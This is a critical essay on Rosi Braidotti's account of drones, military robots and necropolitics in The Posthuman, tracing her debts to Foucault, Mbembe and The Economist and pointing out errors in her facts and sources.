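# Rosi Braidotti on drones, robotic warfare and posthuman necropolitics

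## From biopower to necropolitics: the theory behind Braidotti's account of war

Rosi Braidotti is a feminist philosopher, now emerita at Utrecht University. She took the founding chair in women's studies there in 1988 and a distinguished professorship in 2005 (LaFountain, 2008, *Deleuze, Feminism, and the New European Union*). In *The Posthuman* (2013), she treats drones and military robots as a case of necropolitics, which is power exercised by deciding who may live and who must die.

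Braidotti discusses the weapons in only a few pages of the book's third chapter, "The Inhuman: Life beyond Death". She makes most of her case for calling them necropolitical before that, in an argument about what life is and in her reading of two theorists of power, Michel Foucault and Achille Mbembe.

### Posthumanism, zoe and the inhuman

Braidotti calls the present the posthuman condition. In her view, two old assumptions have lost their hold: that "Man" can serve as the measure of all things, and that humans rank above every other species. Feminist and anti-colonial critics had long objected to the first, arguing that this supposedly universal figure was in practice white, male, heterosexual and a full citizen of a recognised state.

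Her own position, critical posthumanism, gives up the humanist ideal of the self-sufficient individual but keeps a subject who is accountable for what it does. That subject consists largely of its relations. In remarks published by Harvard's Graduate School of Design, she describes a self tied to its environment, to other people, to nonhumans and to data networks it never fully leaves. In *The Posthuman*, she insists that philosophical anti-humanism is different from misanthropy (p. 6). The first example in the book's introduction is a Finnish teenager who shot eight people dead at a school in 2007, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt with the words "Humanity is overrated".

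Braidotti replaces "Man" with zoe at the centre of her thought. Greek had two words for life: *bios*, roughly the life a person leads within a community, and *zoe*, the fact of being alive, which humans share with animals. Philosophers have usually ranked bios above zoe, and Braidotti reverses the ranking. For her, zoe is a non-human, self-organising force that runs through all species. She supports this with Spinoza's monism, the doctrine that reality is one substance with no gulf between mind and matter. On this view, nature and culture form a continuum that includes technology as much as it includes organisms.

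Zoe, however, "can be a threatening force, as well as a generative one" (p. 112), and Braidotti's examples include epidemics. Because zoe continues when any particular organism dies, a theory built on it cannot draw a sharp line between living and dying (p. 115), which is how her philosophy of life comes to address killing.

Braidotti uses "the inhuman" in two senses in the chapter, and both have a precedent in *The Inhuman*, a book by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard that she summarises on pages 108 and 109. Lyotard's first sense is the way advanced capitalism commodifies people and manipulates them in the name of efficiency. His second is a deeper inhumanity inside each person, a core of strangeness that is neither rational nor willed. He thinks this core makes us human and is where people can still resist the first kind of inhumanity.

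Braidotti keeps Lyotard's two senses of "inhuman" but changes both. The first becomes the cruelty of present practices, for which she often writes "inhuman(e)". The second widens to cover everything non-human in a person, including the animal, the planetary and, in the end, death. She also holds that Lyotard's version belongs to an earlier technology, because machines now mingle with flesh and the line between human and machine that thrilled modernist artists has blurred. Her "inhuman" therefore applies both to a massacre, in the first sense, and to mortality, in the second. Using one word for both makes it easier to slip from discussing a death that somebody inflicted to discussing death in general.

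Braidotti brings up war early, quoting the anthropologist Paul Rabinow on the "malign connection between knowledge and the military" in the twentieth century, including his claim that close to three quarters of Cold War research spending served military ends (p. 108). She concludes that violence is part of modern science, not an accident of how it is used.

### Foucault and Mbembe

Braidotti works from the idea of biopower that Foucault (1976) set out on 17 March 1976, in the eleventh lecture of the Paris course published in English as *"Society Must Be Defended"*. Foucault contrasts the old sovereign's power to cause death or let live with a newer power to make live and let die, two formulas that Harcourt (2015) sets side by side in *Introducing "Society Must Be Defended"*. A king displayed his power chiefly by killing or by refraining from it, whereas a modern state counts births and infections,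 vaccinates, insures, and tries to raise the average length of life. Foucault calls this management of bodies and populations biopower.

Foucault then has to explain why states devoted to keeping people alive have also killed on an enormous scale. His answer is racism. As Mendieta puts it in a study of the course, racism brings the power to kill back into a form of rule that had seemed to be about life. Foucault uses the word for a division of the population between those whose life the state fosters and those whose death supposedly makes the rest healthier. He links the growth of racism to colonisation, though the division need not follow skin colour. His idea of killing includes indirect forms, such as exposing people to death, multiplying their risk of it, or expelling them.

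In *Necropolitics*, Mbembe (2003), a Cameroonian historian and political theorist who works in Johannesburg, adopts the concept of biopower but finds it insufficient. He thinks it explains how a state kills some people while protecting others, but explains much less about places where destroying people is the project itself. He writes against a tradition that treats sovereignty as a society's capacity to make its own laws. His subject is sovereignty whose central project is the use of human existence as an instrument and, in a later translation carried by the news site New Frame, "the material destruction of human bodies and populations".

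Mbembe's cases are colonial. The slave on the plantation has lost a home, rights over their own body and any political status, and the owner keeps them alive in a state of injury. In the colony, European restraints on war no longer apply. Mbembe calls the occupation of Palestine "the most accomplished form of necropower" because, as Henao Castro explains in *Necropolitics*, it combines discipline, biopolitics and necropolitics in one system. Such rule creates what Mbembe calls death-worlds, in which vast populations live in conditions that give them the status of the living dead.

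The term has since spread well beyond these cases. Mbembe published a book on it in French in 2016 and in English in 2019, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Achille Mbembe* (2020) applies it to wars, the refugee "crisis", ecocide and impoverishment. Braidotti also uses the term more broadly, and did so before Mbembe's book appeared.

### What Braidotti makes of them

Braidotti begins by objecting that social theorists class famine, homelessness, new epidemics, child soldiers, addiction and assisted suicide as *bio*-politics. "What does life (bios) have to do with it, though?" she asks (p. 115). Scholars since Foucault have described the management of the living in great detail, and she wants the management of dying described with the same precision.

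Braidotti returns to Foucault himself rather than following Rabinow, Nikolas Rose and Roberto Esposito, who had developed biopower into a kind of citizenship in which people take responsibility for their own genes and health. She grants that this makes people more lucid about their bodies. But she argues that when governments are cutting public health care, it shifts the cost of care onto people who smoke, drink or overeat (p. 116). She prefers the earlier Foucault, who studied how power produces its subjects, and draws from him the claim that "bio-power also involves the management of dying" (p. 119). This claim is well supported, since letting die is half of Foucault's own formula for biopower.

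Braidotti then takes the term "necropolitics" from Mbembe. She writes that biopower and necropolitics are "two sides of the same coin" (p. 122) and credits the point to his essay, without citing a page. The image fits her argument better than his, because it implies that the two always occur together, whereas Mbembe concludes that biopower cannot account for the ways in which death now subjugates life. Braidotti thus presents necropolitics as an elaboration of Foucault, while Mbembe had offered it as a correction. If necropolitics is the reverse side of biopower, it occurs wherever states or companies manage life, in a Dutch hospital as much as in Gaza. If it is a distinct kind of rule, one has to say where it operates and who exercises it.

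Braidotti then extends the concept further, beyond humans. After quoting Mbembe on the destruction of human bodies and populations, she adds, "And not only human, I might add, but also planetary" (p. 122). This follows from her idea of zoe. If life is one force across species, then power over life and power over death both reach animals, seeds and ecosystems. Industrial farming and the patenting of organisms give her plenty of evidence for power over life, but the claim about power over death is harder to support. Necropolitics in Mbembe's sense is about deciding who must die, and nobody decides on an extinction in that way. Braidotti herself quotes the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's remark that a nuclear war would have been a conscious decision, while climate change is "an unintended consequence of human actions as a species" (p. 111). She does not say whether or how the concept still applies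 when nobody decides.

Braidotti takes the last part of this theory, which concerns how power sorts populations, from the American sociologist Patricia Clough (pp. 117-118). Biotechnology and data processing treat a body as a carrier of information about what it can do now and what it may do later. Analysts pool this information into statistical profiles and manage each person as a bundle of risk factors, a "dividual" in the term that Clough takes from Gilles Deleuze. They use the profiles to rank populations by their chance of survival. Braidotti argues that this ranking is what Foucault meant by racism, even when the scale is genetic and has nothing to do with pigmentation. Because it also ranks populations by their nearness to death, it allows, in Clough's words, "the healthy life of some populations to necessitate the death of others".

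Braidotti's link to Foucault is sound up to a point, because he did count raising a group's risk of death as killing. But she says this kind of control goes beyond his biopolitics, although he had already described rates and probabilities across a population. Her examples, public debates over HIV drugs and malaria vaccines, also fit the genetic account badly. Poor patients went without HIV drugs because of prices and patents, and nobody needed a genetic profile to exclude them. The inequality is real, but the mechanism she gives for it is mostly conjecture.

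### The quarrel with Agamben

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben had already put death at the centre of biopolitics in *Homo Sacer*, and Braidotti devotes two pages to rejecting his approach. For Agamben, sovereign power shows itself by stripping a person of political standing until only bare life remains, which can be killed without the killing counting as murder. Both use the word zoe, but in almost opposite senses. Agamben means what remains when power has taken everything else away, whereas Braidotti means a force that no power fully contains.

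She objects that Agamben takes mortality as the fixed horizon for any discussion of life. She calls this a "fixation on Thanatos" (p. 121), traces it to Heidegger, and blames it for a mood of loss and melancholy that makes critics gloomy about both power and technology. She says she writes as an embodied female subject who can reproduce the species, and from that position she finds it short-sighted to define life by its end. She sides instead with philosophers in Spinoza's tradition, including Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Édouard Glissant, who begin from what life generates. She builds on this an affirmative ethics of turning horror and pain into new relations and action.

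This is a fair point about emphasis, but it does not refute Agamben. His thesis concerns what law and sovereignty do to people, and the fact that it is depressing is no evidence against it. Braidotti also relies on that thesis more than she admits. She describes war in terms of an "unrestricted sovereign right to kill" and, quoting Mbembe, "zones of exception", vocabulary that goes back to Agamben. In *Waste of Humanity and Sovereign Power*, Teles reads Mbembe's essay as partly an interpretation of Agamben that applies the concepts of bare life and the state of exception to colonial rule. Braidotti therefore cannot easily applaud Mbembe while dismissing Agamben.

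Braidotti also mistakenly credits Agamben with Mbembe's idea that the colonial plantation is the prototype of this kind of power (p. 120). Agamben's prototype is the camp.

### The new wars

Braidotti then turns to armed conflict after the Cold War. She reports a "dramatic increase in warfare" and a deep change in how people wage it (p. 122), but gives no figures for the increase. The change involves both "intelligent" unmanned weapons and dismembered, humiliated bodies.

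In this account, armies have been privatised, and militias, regional lords, security firms and states all claim a right to kill. They target the infrastructure that a society needs to function, such as roads, power lines, airports and hospitals. Braidotti takes the term "infrastructural warfare" from Mbembe and the idea of war as a vast logistical operation from the French theorist Paul Virilio. Western coalitions fight many of these wars in the name of humanitarian aid, but she sees them as often being neo-colonial ventures to secure minerals and other resources, though she doesn't name a particular war.

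Populations also break up into rebels, child soldiers, victims and refugees, and the survivors of an exodus end up in camps. Braidotti takes this list from Mbembe and adds no examples of her own, so she presents refugees as a product of the new wars and hardly as people who act in them.

Her overarching claim is that power now hands out "different degrees of 'humanity'" (p. 123). Older hierarchies defined the lesser human as the opposite of the full one, as with woman and man or native and European. She argues that the new hierarchies follow a narrower logic of opportunity and exploit whatever life is available. Her account of the cruelty relies on the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who wrote in 1998 about mutilation, rape and murder among people who had lived as neighbours. She calls this "the specifically inhuman edge of the posthuman condition" (p. 124). It is a strange example, since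 killing a neighbour at close quarters requires no advanced technology. She also quotes a passage on the new "military humanism", which she credits to Noam Chomsky via a 1997 book. That date must be wrong, because the passage mentions the "axis of evil", a phrase from 2002.

Much of the vocabulary of these pages is Mbembe's. Braidotti keeps his idea of power as the administration of death, along with the private armies, the wrecked infrastructure and the death-worlds, but she leaves out the particular territories and rulers he was writing about and applies his account to the present age in general. Mbembe uses "infrastructural warfare" to describe how the Israeli army bulldozed houses, dug up roads and destroyed electricity transformers in the occupied territories. His list of militias and private armies describes African states that had lost their monopoly on violence. In *The Posthuman*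 the same list describes what "the old-fashioned army" in general has turned into (p. 123).

Race fades in the same way. Braidotti cites Frantz Fanon and Aimé Césaire, and she calls the sorting of populations racism. But in Mbembe, race marks out those whom the sovereign may kill, and the sovereign learns to kill them in the colony. Braidotti's degrees of humanity have no such history, so they don't explain why some people end up at the bottom. This loss matters particularly for the weapons. Mbembe's pages on Palestine already list unmanned aircraft among the tools of occupation, next to helicopters and satellites, whereas Braidotti takes her drones from the press. His account leads readers to ask which people live under the aircraft and who governs them, while hers leads more readily to what such machines do to "us", the societies that build them.

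### From suicide bombers to drones

Braidotti made this argument before the book. Her essay *Bio-Power and Necro-Politics* (Braidotti, 2007), written for the Vienna art magazine *springerin*, already contains the sentence about the two sides of the same coin, with a footnote to Mbembe's whole article. Her own note says the essay first appeared in German. It also makes the case against Agamben, at times in the same words as the book but more bluntly. For example, its passage on finitude includes the sentence "Death is overrated", which she left out of the matching page in 2013.

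Braidotti's military examples change between 2007 and 2013. In 2007 she illustrates the politics of death with industrial-scale war, the privatization of armies and global conflicts, and she singles out "suicide bombers in the war on terror". She does not mention drones or robots. The choice of suicide bombers is instructive because Mbembe's essay also ends with them, and because their weapon is their own body, which makes them nearly the opposite of remote operators. In 2013 she still cites private armies, in almost the same words, but mentions suicide bombers only in a list of women who kill (p. 114).

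*Deleuze and law* (Braidotti, Colebrook and Hanafin, 2009) is a collection on law and the living body, with biopower as its central concept. Braidotti's own chapter places Deleuze between "Bio/Zoe Power and Necro-Politics". The phrase "Ways of Dying", from the title of *The Politics of Life Itself and New Ways of Dying* (Braidotti, 2010), reappears as a heading in *The Posthuman*.

In the 2010 chapter, Braidotti gives zoe a harsher side. She writes that life as absolute vitality "can hurt" because it is always more than a single body can take. Her example from political violence is the attack of 11 September 2001. She says there was no reason why some people went to work in the World Trade Center that morning while others missed the train, and she advises against looking for a meaning in the pain.

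In the Marxist polemic *It Is Time To Give Up Liberal, Bourgeois Theories*, Torrant criticizes this passage, arguing that the deaths look random only from the standpoint of the individual and that global inequality had made the attack possible. The criticism is partly unfair, because "why me?" is a survivor's question and Braidotti's answer to it is probably right. But necropolitics was supposed to explain who exposes whom to death, and chance cannot explain that.

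The cases Braidotti uses to introduce drones in *The Posthuman* are all later than this chapter. An American Predator took part in the attack on Muammar Gaddafi's convoy in Libya in October 2011. *The Economist* published its issue on "Morals and the Machine", from which she takes most of her examples of robots, in June 2012.

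## Drones and military robots in The Posthuman

Drones first appear in the book's introduction (pp. 8-9), where Braidotti describes the death of Muammar Gaddafi, the deposed ruler of Libya. French jets and an American Predator drone bombed his convoy. The Predator had taken off from a base in Sicily, and its operator controlled it by satellite from a base outside Las Vegas. Rebels then captured Gaddafi in his home town of Sirte, beat him and shot him. Braidotti dates the events to 10 October 2011, but Gaddafi died on 20 October, and the newspaper report she cites came out the next day.

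Elsewhere in the book, she uses the word "assemblage" for a working combination of people and machines in which no member is the sole agent. She doesn't apply it to Gaddafi's death, but it fits. The Predator helped to break up his convoy, and men on the ground killed him. The operator in Nevada depended on a satellite link, an airfield in Italy, French pilots and Libyan fighters who were not under American command. Neither the footage of Gaddafi's bleeding body, which suggests a lynching, nor the drone's video feed, which suggests an air strike on some vehicles, shows everything that happened.

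Braidotti complains that the world's media dwelt on the body and neglected the "tele-thanatological machines", her term for machines that kill at a distance, from the Greek for "far" and "death". She may be right about the emphasis. But she also speaks of a "denial" of the drone's role, which her own footnote contradicts, since *The Daily Telegraph* had reported that role within a day.

She then asks whether the man who flew the Predator from a computer room counts as a pilot, and how he differs from the crew who flew the Enola Gay over Hiroshima and Nagasaki. (The Enola Gay bombed only Hiroshima; another aircraft, Bockscar, bombed Nagasaki.) She leaves both questions open. One difference is that the 1945 crew could have died over their target, while the operator in Nevada could drive home after his shift. Another is that the crew looked down on a city, whereas a drone's camera can follow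 one person for hours, so the operator may know much more about his victims despite being much further away.

Braidotti calls contemporary weapons posthuman because of the "intense technological mediation within which they operate" (p. 9). Her definition fits an atomic bomb at least as well as a Predator drone, so it cannot separate the new wars from the old ones.

### The weapons survey and its sources

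The third chapter returns to the subject with a survey of military robots (pp. 124-127). Nearly all of it paraphrases *The Economist* of 2 June 2012, with additions from two *Guardian* articles of the same year. Braidotti cites the magazine under the title of its editorial, "Morals and the machine", which also appeared online as The Economist's *Robot ethics* (2012). But most of her details come from a longer report in the same issue, "March of the robots". Law in Action's *Military Robots and Automated Killing* reprints long extracts from that report. An argument she attributes to "The Economist" may therefore be the magazine's opinion or a remark by someone its reporter interviewed.

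Braidotti calls the machines a "techno-bestiary". The Sand Flea, a 5 kg robot, can jump onto a roof nine metres up. The dog-like LS3 trots behind a soldier with up to 180 kg of supplies, and the briefcase-sized SUGV can pick a man out of a crowd and follow him. Among the aircraft, the Dutch DelFly weighs less than a gold wedding ring. The American Avenger costs $15 million and carries up to 2.7 tonnes of bombs and equipment at more than 740 km/h. The Fire Shadow, a missile that can travel 100 km, circles for hours until an operator sends it at a target or calls it off.

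Only the last two of these are weapons; the others film, carry or follow. Braidotti nevertheless calls unmanned ground vehicles, along with drones, "by far the most effective new weapons" (p. 125), although the soldiers in Law in Action's extracts used ground robots to scout caves and clear roadside bombs. She also doesn't distinguish prototypes from equipment in service. The makers of LS3, for instance, said only that armies could have it within three years.

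Braidotti makes a more serious error in counting drone strikes. She writes that the CIA's drones attacked targets in Pakistan three times in 2005 and 76 times "last year", including one strike "crucial to killing Gaddafi in Libya" (p. 125). In the original, all 76 strikes were in Pakistan, "last year" was 2011, and the sentence does not mention Gaddafi. She has included an attack in Libya in a count for Pakistan and attributed it to the CIA, although she says in her own introduction that the aircraft left from an Air Force base.

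Just before those figures, the report cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, which found that CIA drones had killed more than 2,400 people in Pakistan in eight years. Of these, 479 were civilians, or about one in five. Braidotti includes what an Avenger can lift but not how many people drones had killed, although she had asked for the management of dying to be described as precisely as the management of life.

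### Do drones make killing too easy?

Braidotti takes this question from *The Economist*, along with its answer, "Not necessarily". Drones send back so much data that Western armies now fight by committee. Government lawyers and others watch the video and can stop a strike that is illegal or "would look bad on CNN". These observers also don't face the stress of combat. She presents this as the magazine's view, but the reporter got it from Mary Cummings, a robotics researcher at MIT. Braidotti also cites drone pilots who told *The Guardian* that their work takes a different kind of courage and great accuracy, and that officers, analysts and lawyers watch them do it.

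She ends the passage by saying that drones "do not kill more 'easily' in any sense of the term" (p. 126), without attributing the claim to anyone. She is probably summarizing the pilots' case rather than giving her own view, since she says in the next sentence that critics think otherwise, but the text allows either reading.

The claim is wrong if it covers every sense of "easily". The concern in the original report was that a government may be more inclined to attack if robots keep its soldiers safe and it need not send troops onto foreign soil. Lawyers in an operations room can stop a particular strike, but they don't make a president more reluctant to order others. Braidotti keeps the question but leaves out the concern behind it, so she discusses the working conditions of pilots instead of whether states will start wars more readily.

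She also omits the best military argument for drones, which is that they protect soldiers. The part of the report that *Robots go to war* (2012) reproduces opens with a Taliban ambush near Kabul in August 2008 that killed ten French soldiers. A specialist at the French military academy of Saint-Cyr thought a single scout drone might have prevented it, and France re-equipped its forces accordingly. This protection is the main benefit of these machines, but it is also the source of the worry about them.

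Braidotti reports the editorial's argument that robot soldiers would not rape women, burn down houses in anger or make erratic decisions under stress (p. 126). This argument has some force for crimes that soldiers commit on impulse, but none for crimes they commit under orders, which a machine would be less likely to refuse than a frightened conscript. It also applies less to drones, which mostly do the work of jets and artillery, whose crews rarely meet the villagers they bomb. Braidotti doesn't mention a better argument in the same report, made by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argues that software could calculate that a missile would damage a nearby religious building and call off the attack.

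On the other side, Braidotti places critics "who include former US President Jimmy Carter". She quotes their view from *The Guardian* that drone strikes are "extrajudicial executions" that violate sovereignty, damage America's moral standing and feed extremism. She adds that these critics want a complete ban on autonomous battlefield weapons. But a person decided to fire in the strikes they condemned, which were carried out by remote control, so a ban on weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision would not have stopped them.

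The ban in this passage probably comes from the editorial. In the abridgement in *RoboEthics* (2012), *The Economist* itself raises a ban as a way of avoiding hard questions, then rejects it, arguing that autonomous robots could do much more good than harm. Braidotti seems to have attributed the proposal to Carter's side and only the rejection to the magazine.

She also says that engineers, philosophers and activists formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in Berlin in 2012. In fact, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow founded it in 2009, and it held a workshop in Berlin in 2010. The mistake doesn't affect her argument much, but it makes the opposition to military robots look newer than it was.

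### What Braidotti says in her own voice

After three pages of this, Braidotti comments only briefly that readers can marvel at the technology but also wonder about the "inhuman risks involved in post-anthropocentric weaponry" (p. 127). She doesn't say what the risks are or how likely they are.

Braidotti also finds it striking how much academic research has gone into "these killing robots", and sees a new phase in the old bond between universities and the military. The concern is reasonable. *Robots and respect*, a philosophical paper on autonomous weapons, also mentions universities, alongside military laboratories, as places where researchers work on machines that could select and destroy targets unsupervised. But Braidotti links none of the armed machines in her own survey to a university. The machines she does link to universities are the DelFly, built at Delft, and the products of two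 companies that grew out of MIT, all of which appear in her survey as scouts and carriers.

She then moves from drones to border control, but doesn't name any machine that border forces use. Following the sociologist Bülent Diken, she calls refugees and asylum seekers the ultimate subjects of necropolitics. She borrows Agamben's figure of *homo sacer*, the person anyone may kill, a few pages after rejecting his philosophy. From Mark Duffield she takes a distinction between "insured" people, whom welfare states and bureaucracies protect, and "uninsured" people, whom rich countries try to contain (pp. 127-128). Braidotti doesn't connect this distinction to drones, but it is more useful for thinking about them than anything in the survey, because it suggests who is likely to live underneath them.

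### Machines that decide

Her fullest statement on autonomous machines comes earlier, in the first chapter (pp. 43-45). It is based on a distinction between a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who monitors a machine that acts by itself. *The Economist* took the second phrase from a 2009 US Air Force report, which predicted that better artificial intelligence would eventually let robots make lethal decisions, if the legal and ethical issues could be resolved.

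Braidotti turns this forecast into a description of the present. She writes that only the ethical and legal issues remain, "while the cognitive capacities are already in place" (p. 44). In 2012 that was true only of narrow tasks. The Goalkeeper, an automatic gun on ships, could already shoot down an incoming missile without human input, but telling a fighter from a civilian is a very different problem. Braidotti also drops a qualification from the editorial. In the text reprinted as Innovation Toronto's *As robots grow more autonomous, society needs to develop rules to manage them*, machines that make life-or-death decisions will be "assuming—or at least appearing to assume—moral agency", while Braidotti writes that they "assume agency".

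Braidotti may have dropped "moral" deliberately, because she denies that machines have morals. She holds that technology is "normatively neutral" (p. 44) and rejects claims that it has moral intentions built into it. She disagrees here with the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that people and their tools are too closely bound up to be treated separately, and that artefacts help to guide moral decisions. In her account, Verbeek moves moral intention out of human consciousness and into artefacts (pp. 41-42). She thinks this tacitly attributes humanist ethics to the machine and makes people over-confident about what it will do.

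Braidotti's neutrality thesis is sound as a warning that nobody should trust a drone to be good because an engineer has described it as ethical. But it does not refute the weaker claim she quotes from Verbeek, that "technologies contribute actively to how humans do ethics", which can be true of a machine with no morals. For example, a drone's video link can allow a lawyer thousands of kilometres away to stop a strike, which changes who makes the moral decision and what that person knows. Braidotti's own account of fighting by committee supports Verbeek's claim.

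Braidotti can consistently call weapons both neutral and "death-technologies", her term in the introduction, if "neutral" means only that a machine has no moral purposes of its own. Her argument needs this sense, since she explains that technologies "are not endowed with intrinsic humanistic agency" (p. 45). The two descriptions conflict if "neutral" means that a technology is equally suited to good and bad uses. Her example of activists who track Japanese whalers with a drone costing less than $800 shows that small unmanned aircraft have many uses, but an aircraft built to carry 2.7 tonnes of bombs has fewer. Braidotti never separates the two senses, so a defender of the arms industry could quote her sentence on neutrality with approval.

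### Who answers for a strike

Braidotti reports all three of *The Economist*'s proposals for governing such machines (pp. 44-45). First, laws should settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when something goes wrong, with detailed logs to show how the machine reached its decision. Second, the machines' ethical judgements should seem right to most people. Third, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policy-makers should draw up the rules together. The magazine thought the need for logs might rule out neural networks, which learn from examples, in favour of systems that follow set rules. Braidotti garbles this detail by describing the choice as one between rule-following systems and "decision-making systems", although both make decisions.

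Braidotti welcomes the editorial as posthuman because, she says, it envisages an assemblage of human and non-human actors instead of assuming that the individual human self is the deciding factor. She is pleased that a conservative magazine calls for experiment instead of a return to humanist values, and she agrees that this is no time for nostalgia. Yet a humanist could endorse the editorial's first two proposals, since the first is a search for the human being at fault and the second defers to what most people already think is right.

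In the same issue of the magazine, Emmanuel Goffi of the French air-force academy warned that, as robots become more autonomous, it will be very hard to decide who should answer for a "bloody blunder". A later editorial, The Economist's *Taming terminators*, argues that weapons are tools and not moral agents, so whoever brings one to the battlefield must answer for what it does. It starts from much the same premise as Braidotti's neutrality thesis and reaches an old-fashioned conclusion about human responsibility.

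Braidotti also insists that there must be some subject who can be "the site for political and ethical accountability", though it need not be a single self or exclusively human (p. 102). This works best if the subject is an institution, such as an air force or a coalition, which can open its records, pay compensation and change its rules. But inside an assemblage everyone can blame somebody else, and treating the whole as one agent hides important differences between what each person did. In Gaddafi's case, an operator who fires on an armed convoy in wartime has done something quite different from a man who shoots a prisoner, even though both contributed to the same death.

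Braidotti's idea that accountability is always "partial", because each subject acts from a particular place (p. 49), is the beginning of an answer. Applied to a drone strike, it could mean that the operator answers for firing, the commander for the order, the manufacturer for the design and the government for the campaign. Braidotti does not work this out, and to do so she would first need *The Economist*'s proposal about logs.

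Braidotti reports the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons without endorsing or rejecting it, and neither the fourth chapter nor the Conclusion, where drones get only passing mentions, takes it up. She does list weapons "capable of human-free decision making" among the destructive features of the new wars (p. 139). But if the human individual should no longer be the measure of all things, it isn't obvious why leaving humans out of the decision should be alarming. The best reply available to her is that when a machine decides alone, there may be nobody to hold accountable for the death.

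That could support a ban, as could other arguments. *Robots and respect* finds the theoretical case that such weapons are "evil in themselves" weaker than critics have claimed, but still strong enough to require a ban on developing and deploying them. Because Braidotti prefers experiment to humanist values, she has no way to choose between that conclusion and the magazine's.

### The animals of Sarajevo

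Braidotti discusses the people whom drones kill by mistake at the very end of the chapter. She writes that those who become "collateral damage" are closer in status to the animals in Sarajevo's zoo than to the Geneva Convention's idea of a casualty of war (p. 142). She says NATO bombing had freed the animals, which roamed the streets, terrified and terrifying, until "friendly fire" killed them.

She gives no source for the story, and it is probably misplaced. The animals in Sarajevo's zoo died of hunger and gunfire in 1992, during the Bosnian Serb siege of the city and three years before NATO's main bombing campaign. Animals did escape into the streets of Belgrade after a German air raid in 1941, a scene that Emir Kusturica recreated in his film *Underground*.

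The comparison still has merit because people under a drone may not know who is watching them or why, and may have no way to surrender to an aircraft. If a strike kills them, the state responsible may never learn their names. The image also fits Braidotti's belief that one force of life runs through all species, since it presents a bombed city as a disaster for everything that lives there.

Braidotti describes the dead as closer in status to zoo animals. The comparison accurately describes how they were treated, but applying it to their status concedes too much to whoever fired, because civilians, unlike animals, have a legal claim against the people who bomb them. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and limit the harm an army may do to them when it strikes something else. If a state breaks those rules, the victims' families can say so, in court if a court will hear them.

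The animals in Braidotti's comparison are also dangerous, and they frighten the inhabitants until somebody shoots them. The comparison unfortunately suggests that the people killed were dangerous too, when they died because an analyst mistook them for a threat. A few lines later she quotes Conrad's "Exterminate the brutes!" and says that it "knows no species boundaries today". In *Heart of Darkness*, Kurtz writes those words about Africans. Colonial rulers had long called the people they killed animals. Braidotti knows this history well, but she doesn't say how her comparison differs from theirs.

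## Braidotti's answer: an affirmative ethics of death

The comparison with the zoo animals comes on the last page of the chapter, and the closing pages hardly mention war. From page 128 onwards, Braidotti sets out a philosophy of death in general as her answer to the killing she has described.

She changes the subject because she thinks theorists neglect the management of dying. The concept of death, she writes, "remains unitary and un-differentiated" (p. 128), even though armies keep finding new ways to kill. She therefore proposes to list the ways of dying, first violence, disease, poverty, accidents and war, then those that people bring about themselves, such as suicide and burn-out (p. 130).

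This is a good proposal, because such a list could distinguish a death by drone from a death by malaria and show who contributed to each. But Braidotti gives it one paragraph, regrets that she can't do the agenda justice (p. 131), and turns to what death is for any living thing. Her main distinction, between personal and impersonal death, doesn't distinguish the cases on her list, because a drone strike, a cancer and a suicide each involve both.

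### The theory of death

Braidotti takes the distinction between personal and impersonal death from Deleuze. Personal death is the end of an individual ego. Impersonal death is "beyond the ego" (p. 131) and is part of being alive, whoever one is. In a late essay that she cites, Deleuze illustrates the matching idea of impersonal life with a scene from Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*. Riderhood, a despised rogue, has nearly drowned, and the people around him work hard to revive him. They care about the spark of life in him, and they lose interest once he comes round and is Riderhood again.

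Braidotti then claims that death is "already behind us" (p. 132). She accepts that the physical end of the body is still to come (p. 133), but the event of becoming aware that life is limited has already happened. A child who realizes at six that she will die has suffered no injury, but every plan she makes from then on has to fit into a limited time. Braidotti uses the Greek word Chronos for the sequence of dated moments in which each person's death has its place, and Aion for a continuous present in which everything is always becoming something else. Death as an event belongs to Aion, so people live alongside it and can make friends with it.

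This may well help someone who dreads dying. But Braidotti goes too far when she says that what people fear most, "our being dead", is already behind them. Being dead still lies ahead of the child, even after her discovery. Likewise, someone in Waziristan who can hear a drone overhead fears what may happen tonight.

The continuum of life and death follows from zoe, the force that carries on when any organism dies. Braidotti's example is the salmon, which swims upstream to spawn and then dies (p. 134). She concludes that Eros and Thanatos, the drives towards life and death in psychoanalysis, are one force. She thinks humans also want to die, but each in their own way (p. 135). She calls a life shaped with its end in view "virtual suicide". The phrase is unfortunate, because she is mostly recommending that people live deliberately.

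Becoming-imperceptible is the point at which the self stops holding itself apart and merges into the life around it (pp. 136-137). Death is the extreme case, but people can practise this merging while alive. Braidotti adapts the hikers' rule about taking only memories and leaving only footsteps, and recommends writing "as if already gone", an attitude she associates with Virginia Woolf. A woman of seventy who plants walnut trees, knowing that strangers will eat most of the nuts, is doing roughly what Braidotti has in mind. The theory has no afterlife, but the relations a person belonged to continue without them. Braidotti links this to a duty to leave later generations a world worth living in (p. 138).

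### From death to politics

Braidotti relies on other writers to apply this ethics to politics. She takes her argument about law from Patrick Hanafin, a legal theorist at Birkbeck (pp. 128-129). In her summary, liberal law rests on a social contract between people who want to survive, and the state that protects them also disciplines and controls their bodies. The state recognises them as full citizens only when they come to it as victims seeking reparation for a loss they must prove. Hanafin wants legal theory to start from people's relations with one another and with the places where they live, and to think with death instead of against it. The hope seems to be that people who have accepted their mortality are harder to govern through fear.

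Braidotti presents Hanafin's work as new theory that fills the gap she has identified, but it is not very independent support. Hanafin was responding to her book *Transpositions* (2006) in a series of short papers that grew out of a panel discussion with Braidotti in November 2008. The series also includes Baraitser's *On reading transpositions* (2010).

Hanafin's complaint fits some cases. An army that pays a family for a dead son may expect the payment to end the matter. But families in Pakistan often could not get relatives killed by drones recognised even as victims, because for years the American government would not officially acknowledge the CIA's strikes there.

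Braidotti takes an "ethos of engagement" (p. 129) from the American political theorist William Connolly. This means working with existing political conditions, including horrific ones, to produce unexpected consequences. The best example in her book, though she doesn't connect it with Connolly, is the activists who used a cheap drone to track whalers and so found a peaceful use for a technology with a military past. But the ethos doesn't specify which consequences to aim for. A government that adds lawyers to its drone operations is also engaging with present conditions, and it may carry on bombing for longer as a result.

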